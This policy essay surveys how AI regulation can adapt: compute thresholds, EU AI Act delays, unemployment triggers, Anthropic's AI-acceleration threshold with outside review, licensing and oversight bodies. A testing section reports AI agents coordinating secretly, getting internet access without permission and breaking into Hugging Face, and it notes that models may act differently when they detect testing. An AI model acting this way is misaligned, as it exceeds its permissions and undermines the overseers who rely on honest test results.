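| | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 12 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| After one year | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| After two years | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |
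| After three years | 1.25 × 10^24 | 10^22 | 8 × 10^19 |

At Ho's central rate of progress, a developer could reproduce the ability after three years with ten chips instead of 10,000, running for 12 days and using a thousandth of the computation at which the law applies. At the slowest rate, the developer would still need 1,250 chips, while at the fastest a single chip could do the work in less than a day. The European and Californian thresholds are only one year of progress apart at the central rate.

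Estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and partly because analysts measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year from better algorithms when training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks instead at the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computation, whatever the source of the savings. (MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.) The second approach suits a regulator better, since a model is just as dangerous whether its developer saved computation with better data or better algorithms. But it relies on few models and on subjective weights.

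Small developers might also benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Ho, the older design needed about six times as much computation as the Transformer in a very small training run, and 26 times as much in a run thirty times larger. If most improvements work like this, a developer with ten chips would get only part of the gain. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so any conclusion about models near the legal thresholds is an extrapolation.

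Regulators could change the threshold, but two papers differ on the direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that thresholds will rise, so that they continue to cover only a few of the most advanced systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they should fall as dangerous abilities become cheaper. Both can be right because a threshold meant to capture the most advanced systems has a different target from one meant to capture dangerous abilities.

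The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In three years, a threshold that followed those models would rise from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27, while one that followed a fixed ability would fall to 10^22 at Ho's central rate. A single threshold cannot follow both, and the gap between the two would grow fiftyfold every year.

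European officials face this choice now. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July 27 version of the law still set the threshold at 10^25. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but more models that would have seemed alarming in 2023 would escape automatic scrutiny.

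### More ability without more training

Developers can also make a model more capable after most of its training is finished, for example by letting it do more computation each time someone asks a question. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes 20 independent attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer, it will succeed about 88% of the time, with no change in its training computation. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that newer methods of this kind add to a model's abilities after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model.

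Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular kind of task, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. According to Ho, DistilBERT, a small version of Google's early language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability but took only 3% as much computation to train.

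EU officials have tried to close this gap. When they decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, they include the computation behind the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works well when one company makes both models, but a developer that trains on a rival's answers may not know how much computation the rival used.

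The link between computation and ability can also weaken when no one is trying to avoid the law. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. An official who ranked the two by training computation would have put GPT-4.5 first.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", but *Beyond Training* considers them a useful first screen for finding models that deserve a closer look. The second view seems better while the most capable new models still come from companies with enormous computing resources. It would no longer hold if a small laboratory could match their abilities by combining cheap training with heavy computation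 afterwards.

Chan and colleagues suggest basing the strictest reporting duties on how well a company's systems can do AI research, rather than on computation. That ability is much more closely tied to the danger of an intelligence explosion. However, officials can measure it only once a system exists, so they would lose the early warning that measuring computation provides.

### What tests before release can miss

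Officials could test every model before release, however much computation was used to train it. Testers can find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent or break into a computer, but not how it will affect wages, because that depends on how millions of people use it.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge partly for this reason. Competition also affects who gains from automation, even when the software and its test results are identical. If one accountancy firm automates its bookkeeping, it can keep the savings as profit, but if all its rivals do the same, prices fall and customers gain.

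Some harms appear only when many people rely on the same system. An AI recruitment tool might wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If ten employers use different tools with this error rate, and the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. Testing a single tool would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

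AI systems can also affect one another. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Testers examining a single agent could not have seen that coordination, but they could have learned something by running many agents in a sealed environment. Better tests would therefore reveal some of these effects.

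Testing is harder for a whole economy. A trial in one city would show which jobs an AI system replaced, but not how workers would fare if every city adopted it at once, because people who lost work in the trial could look for it in the next city. AI models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, which makes results harder to interpret.

### How AI overtook the EU's AI Act

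The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. For most chatbots, a company would only have to make clear that users were talking to a machine.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. The same language model can screen job applicants, write a poem or help a hacker, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. ChatGPT made such models famous in late 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on these models to the proposal. The final law was published in July 2024.

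*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticizes the Act for relying on categories that assume people can define and contain risk in advance. That criticism fits the 2021 draft better than the final law, which lets the Commission single out a model that nobody anticipated. Lawmakers were also lucky, because if ChatGPT had come out two years later, they would have finished the law without a chapter on the technology that now matters most.

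The high-risk duties had a different problem because the technical standards for them were late. A law can require an AI system to be accurate and robust, but a company needs standards that explain how to show that its system meets those requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By then, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice instead.

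Companies were due to comply with the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, lawmakers adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The last duties will take effect seven years after the Commission's proposal.

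In the regulation, lawmakers blame the delay on missing standards and on governments that were slow to set up national authorities, not on a change in AI. The postponement therefore shows how long officials can take to turn a broad duty into instructions a company can follow. The chapter on general-purpose models is a clearer example of technology overtaking a rule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time.

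The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers cited the widespread use of such systems since they adopted the Act. They could have imagined this harm earlier, because an app that produced fake nude pictures of women had already caused an outcry in 2019, but widespread use showed them how many people would make such images.

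### What research can settle in advance

Research can narrow Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year. Scientists could train old and new models at several scales and measure how much computation each needs. Research could also help answer a question that Chan and colleagues identify, which is whether research experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows the answer, but records of past experiments could help to provide it, and nothing would have to be released to the public.

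Researchers can also study how people might react to a technology before it spreads. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) recommends trying to predict a technology's possible futures, including the rules people might accept. For instance, researchers debated how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable crashes while such cars ran in only a few cities. Lawmakers can learn from such work what people say they want, but it is much less useful for predicting how many drivers will lose their jobs or where they will find work.

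Questions of that kind can be answered only after deployment, because the answers depend on decisions that people have not yet made. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and treats uncertainty as a permanent condition of governing AI. It warns that by the time harms from many interacting systems become visible, it may be too late to correct them. If so, waiting for better evidence is risky, but the warning does little to help lawmakers decide which harms to prevent first.

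Collingridge's answer was to learn by trial and error, and to prefer technologies that people can introduce in small steps and correct easily. An office can try an AI bookkeeper for a month and go back to its old software. This approach fails for a system whose first serious mistake could be irreversible. Officials then have to rely on research and on experience with weaker AI, but they can't predict from either exactly what a superintelligence would do.

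## Ways to write rules that change as knowledge grows

Officials who cannot predict what a superintelligence would do can still decide in advance how a rule should change as they learn more. They can require companies to report facts before imposing any restrictions on them, create duties that apply only once a specified event occurs, let a regulator fill in the details, or give a rule an expiry date. They can also license developers or make them pay for harm they cause. Lawmakers usually combine several of these designs, because each works badly in some circumstances where another works well.

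### Reporting before restricting

A reporting duty requires a company to send specified facts to the government or the public at regular intervals. Officials compare these facts over time and between companies, then decide whether to write a stricter rule. The company loses some staff time and secrecy but can keep operating, so a mistaken reporting duty does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an example of what companies could report. The company published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. A regulator that received the same figures from every large developer might notice, for instance, that AI was doing more of the research while people were checking less of it.

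Publicity alone can change behavior. A 1986 US law required factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law set no limit on releases, but reported releases had fallen by nearly half by the late 1990s. Some of the fall may reflect changes in how factories counted.

A reporting duty can also reward companies for not looking for problems. If companies must report only incidents they know about, a company that barely monitors its AI agents will have a cleaner record than one that watches them closely. The law therefore has to specify how companies look for problems as well as what they report. Even good reports achieve little if nobody has to act on them, which is the main argument for adding triggers.

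### An unemployment trigger from start to finish

A government could pass a law in advance to support cognitive workers who lose their jobs to AI, so that support doesn't depend on lawmakers agreeing in the middle of a crisis. The law might order a review when the three-month average unemployment rate among cognitive workers reaches 4%, and pay each unemployed cognitive worker $2,000 a month once it reaches 6%. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the rate reaches 2.9% by 2030 in the modest case, which would trigger neither step; 4.5% in the substantial case, which would trigger only the review; and 17.9% in the extreme case, which would trigger both.

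If the rate were 3% in January and rose by half a percentage point a month, it would reach the extreme scenario's level in about two and a half years.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.5% | 4.0% | The average reaches the review level |
| May | 5.0% | 4.5% | Statisticians publish April's figure and the review begins |
| July | 6.0% | 5.5% | The monthly rate reaches 6%, but the average does not |
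| August | 6.5% | 6.0% | The average reaches the payment level |
| September | 7.0% | 6.5% | Statisticians publish August's figure and officials check claims |
| October | 7.5% | 7.0% | The first payments arrive |

The money arrives three months after the monthly rate passes 6%. About 100 million Americans work in these occupations, so by then roughly 1.5 million more of them are out of work. A single-month trigger would be faster, but one bad survey sample could set it off. The review is a better way to reduce delay because it gives officials four months to test the payment system before they need it.

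An ordinary recession could set off the same trigger. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in these occupations rose to roughly 6%. The law could also require unemployment to have risen at least one percentage point more among cognitive workers than among everyone else. Recessions usually hit builders and factory workers harder, whereas AI that cannot do physical work should hit office workers first. But if laid-off office workers stopped eating out and renovating their homes, waiters and builders would lose their jobs too. That would narrow the gap between the two groups, and the second condition could then block payments in the kind of crisis the law was meant for.

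Any set of conditions will produce some false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of national unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The US met that condition in July 2024, but no recession followed. In the office-worker example, six months of mistaken payments to 6 million people would cost $72 billion. The money would at least go to people without jobs, and the government could stop paying. A false alarm that closed data centers would be much harder to undo, so a trigger for that should require stronger evidence.

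The figures may also miss the people who most need help, or be unavailable. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not count as a cognitive worker. The employment gap for young workers, the clearest warning sign so far, could therefore grow without setting off the trigger. A government shutdown also prevented the October 2025 unemployment survey. The law should name in advance a substitute for missing figures, such as weekly claims for unemployment insurance.

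People would also have reasons to game the system. A laid-off warehouse worker might describe the job as clerical to qualify, though officials could check this against payroll records. An employer could keep staff on for a few hours a week, and they would still count as employed. Governments can also interfere with the figures. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes the jobs figures, hours after a weak report. A trigger that commits a government to large payments would give it another motive to interfere.

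Lawmakers must also decide when the payments end. Under US rules, a state could offer extended unemployment benefits only while its unemployment was high and also higher than in the previous two years. After 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that states risked failing the second test while millions of people were still looking for work. In December 2010, Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead.

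The labor share would suit slower decisions, such as when to shift taxes from wages to capital. It would capture falling pay as well as lost jobs, but statisticians revise the figures for years, and the share was falling long before today's AI existed.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

A trigger tied to AI's abilities has to rely on measurements that are far less settled than those of unemployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, contains the most important such trigger tested so far. The trigger applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress.

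The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" fairly exactly. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

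In the documents for its public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of those documents. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. It made the announcement on November 10, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of the whole company.

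Anthropic relied on expectations because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A trigger based on test scores would always go off late, because by the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research that produced the model is finished and the model may already be helping to build its successor.

However, expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. A company about to sell shares also has mixed motives, since fast progress is both a danger it must disclose and a sign that its research is going well.

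Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy calls for several measures:

- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems
- systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, including studies of their internal workings
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
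- regular risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's reason, which was that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example if it cannot yet show that the risk of catastrophe is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model.

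*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change from inside the company, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments. But that right shows how little a trigger protects the public when the company it binds can rewrite it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who had believed its earlier promises.

On November 30, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also postponed training its next flagship model until January (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of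 advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The 14-day wait would slow development only modestly. If a new model normally reached the company's researchers every two months, the wait would lengthen each round by at most 23%, and by less in practice because older models would keep helping during it.

### Who should decide that a trigger has been met

Anthropic had come close to the threshold months before it announced anything. In its public August risk report, which covered models up to July 15, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

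METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not. They disagreed more about what Anthropic should have told the public than about the facts.

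An estimate of 1.97 shows why a rule must specify how sure the judge has to be. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%, or somewhat less if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. This estimate fails a test that requires the best estimate to be above 2, but passes one that requires only that a doubling be plausible. Anthropic's policy leaves the determination to the company without specifying a level of confidence.

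Better tests might have settled the matter, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests had "saturated". A test cannot show how much better the next model is once models get nearly everything right. Readers with similar evidence can also reach different conclusions. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's public assessment of October's progress that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

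Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They face some internal checks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can elect a majority of the board. The trust can also request an outside review. But the two decision-makers are also responsible for the company's success or for carrying out its safety policy, so they have reasons to prefer finding an assessment adequate.

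Outside review has caught mistakes. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Reviewers still depend on the company's permission. Anthropic could veto or redact another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change, but evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic could also decline individual data requests in the assessment of research acceleration. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

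No party has the information, independence and authority to decide alone, so the law should divide the task. The company would supply the data. An evaluator that the company neither pays nor can veto would decide, by a fixed deadline and to a stated level of confidence, whether the condition had been met. A public authority would enforce the consequences. For irreversible dangers, the duty should apply once it is plausible that the condition has been met, unless the company proves that it has not. This would produce more false alarms, which are acceptable when the consequence is an inspection or better security but harder to justify when it is a long halt.

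Part of this arrangement has support inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. Evaluators with a legal right of access would not depend on a company's invitation.

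### Broad duties with the details left to a regulator

A legislature can also set a goal, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe low, and let a regulator decide how companies must show that they meet it. The regulator issues standards and can revise them as it learns, without a new law each time, so lawmakers don't have to predict which test will matter in three years.

Anthropic's own policy used to pair fixed levels of danger with fixed safeguards, but the company now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that outside parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

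A broad duty means little until the details are written, as the EU found when its technical standards were late. In the United States, courts may also take years to settle the details, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A regulator with few experts may copy what companies already do. According to GovAI, company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That gave lawmakers a quick start but also gives companies some influence over the standard. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

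### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date makes lawmakers vote again if they want to keep a rule. This addresses the complaint that officials never repeal rules, but lawmakers may still renew them out of habit. In 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

A useful rule can also expire because lawmakers are too busy or deadlocked to renew it. For a tax on automation, that would be tolerable, since a later government could bring the tax back. But a rule that keeps people in charge of automated weapons should stay in force until someone repeals it, so a compulsory review is safer than an expiry date.

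Reviews on a fixed schedule could come too late if AI progress sped up sharply. Lawmakers could instead require a review whenever AI systems' combined score on a set of tests had risen by a set amount, or after two years if it had not. Reviewers should publish the evidence for keeping, tightening or dropping the rule, so that the next reviewers can check whether the earlier review's predictions came true.

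### Licensing

Under licensing, nobody may carry out a covered activity until a regulator approves it. A developer would submit test results, security plans and an argument for safety, and the regulator would grant permission, refuse it or attach conditions. Licensing is the only design considered here that stops every covered activity by default, so it suits activities that could cause irreversible harm.

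Licensing also depends the most on knowing what to require. A license based on an uninformative test would achieve no more than the steamboat inspections of 1838. Delay is another problem. The US drug regulator aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs in about ten months. At the central estimate of a tenfold gain a year, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall almost sevenfold in that time. A careful company could still be waiting for approval while a careless one abroad built the same system at a fraction of the original cost.

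Regulators could reduce the delay by licensing in stages, much as drug developers test a compound on a few volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients. One license might cover training the model, a second using it for AI research inside the company, and a third selling it. A rule that covered only sales would miss the internal use.

### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, people harmed by an AI system can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The government does not have to approve anything beforehand. Because developers may have to pay even for harms that no lawmaker has thought of, they have a reason to prevent them, which makes liability attractive when the effects are unknown.

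The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the danger. Courts would also struggle to trace a wave of job losses to any one company, and after a seizure of power there might be no independent court to sue in.

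Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, as insurers of steam boilers began to do in the 1860s. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s, insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. A similar cap for AI would keep insurers in the market but would leave the public to bear the worst losses.

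### What biologists did after Asilomar

Strict early rules can loosen as evidence comes in, as they did for recombinant DNA research. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments.

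In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

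Researchers then tested the danger directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982, so a few years of strict rules had not prevented a new industry. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to regard the episode as a costly overreaction.

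The NIH could adjust its rules smoothly because it had written them itself, graded them by danger, and allowed research that could prove them unnecessary. AI regulators could do the same. For instance, they could let developers test risky abilities on isolated computers, and relax a precaution when repeated tests found no danger.

The comparison fails when evidence about one system has to apply to a new one. The laboratory bacteria of 1979 were much the same as those of 1975, so reassuring results still held. A test that shows one AI model to be harmless is much weaker evidence about its successor, and a sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

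The comparison is even weaker because a scientist who ignored the NIH rules could lose a grant, while AI companies pay for their own research and compete for enormous profits. The biologists felt some of the same pressure. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco competing to clone the insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

### Choosing a direction without a destination

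Governments often have to act before they agree on how strict the ideal rule would be. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking instead which way policy should move, given what superintelligence would change. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

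For example, one voter might think governments should give economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10, and another might think 7. If superintelligence made ownership far more concentrated, both might have reason to add 2, raising their weights to 4 and 9. They would disagree as much as before but could support the same bill. The change need not be a simple addition, because superintelligence might also make some kinds of inequality irrelevant and others more important.

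The method works only if the arrows at many different positions point in similar directions. Bostrom and colleagues believe some do, and group them under efficiency, allocation, population and process. For example, people with very different politics should want more effort on AI safety and better ways for rivals to cooperate. The paper leaves out directions that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as more attacks on other countries, even if superintelligence gave every country a stronger reason to attack.

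Agreeing on the direction in which rules should change is useful where governments have almost no rules yet. Two legislators who cannot agree on a compute threshold may still agree that developers should report more than they do now. An agreed direction becomes less useful as rules accumulate, because it does not specify where to stop. Reviews can partly solve this problem by letting officials make one change, look at the results and decide whether to make another.

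Some of the proposed policy directions also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want superintelligence to be developed with great care, but also soon enough for people alive today to benefit, and a person with a fatal disease may weigh those aims differently from a healthy one. They also mention that the world could prevent catastrophic coordination failures by favoring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to keep order. Anyone who fears concentrated power would want policy to move in the opposite direction.

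### Uncertainty for firms and discretion for officials

Businesses have good reason to dislike rules that change. A company that spends four years building a data center wants to know what it will be allowed to do with it when it opens. If investors fear that the rules will change unexpectedly, they may demand a higher return, and some projects will not go ahead. Flexible rules also give officials discretion, which they could use to favor a friendly company or punish one that criticized the government.

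Fixed rules are less certain than they look, though. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems less than a month before companies had to comply. Anthropic's early commitment to pause seemed firm, but the company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. When a rule stops making sense, people change it, often in a hurry. A trigger with a published formula can be more predictable, because a company can track how close it is to the threshold and prepare.

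This reply works best for triggers based on public statistics. It is weaker for broad duties and licenses, where officials judge arguments case by case, and for thresholds like Anthropic's, which require a forecast. Lawmakers can limit officials' discretion by setting a range within which the regulator may adjust a rule, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court.

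A law can also require notice before a rule changes. Six months' notice would help a company plan, but a dangerous system could appear and spread in that time. One compromise is to require notice of ordinary changes but allow emergency orders that take effect at once and lapse after 60 days unless the legislature confirms them. An official could still abuse such an order, but the company would know when it was due to end and could challenge it in the meantime.

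## What oversight bodies would do and what exists now

An emergency order works only if officials learn about the emergency and can make a company obey. Overseeing superintelligence would involve gathering knowledge, setting standards, verifying that developers meet them, enforcing them and sharing the benefits. As of December 2026, several public bodies study advanced AI and a few can punish a company, but none can inspect AI development worldwide.

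### Gathering knowledge

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. No law requires companies to give it access to their models. On November 29, 2026, its leaders warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there are "no known methods" to ensure that a model always behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also said current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

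Some evidence on automated research comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. That figure depends on the price OpenAI puts on its agents' time, and outsiders who can't see the calculation can't tell how much research the agents did.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also tests models by agreement with their developers. The leading proposal to strengthen it is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Developers would send it measurements of how far AI is automating AI research, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically.

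The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objects that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. Steamboat inspectors also lacked a standard in 1838, but CAISI would at least have the task of finding a good test. Some cooperation with the companies is hard to avoid while they have most of the data.

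The UN has a scientific panel on AI with a wider remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but climate scientists can use public temperature records. Much of the evidence about advanced AI is inside a few companies that the UN panel has no right to enter.

| Body | Can it demand information from developers? | Published size | Main concern |
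|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Safety and security |
| CAISI | No | About $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Security and standards |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Over 125 staff in 2025, with 36 in the model safety unit in mid-2026 | Safety and fundamental rights |
| UN scientific panel | No | 40 expert members | Safety and economic effects |

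The institutes that know most about advanced models therefore have little authority, while the EU's office has authority but few people to use it.

### Setting standards

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for the most advanced models. The standards could cover how much research AI does on its own inside a company, which automated work should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI stressed that the standards would not be licenses or compulsory reviews before release.

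OpenAI went further on November 30, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

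They suggested a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Better models score lower. The score takes little compute to calculate and is hard to "saturate", because no model can predict text perfectly.

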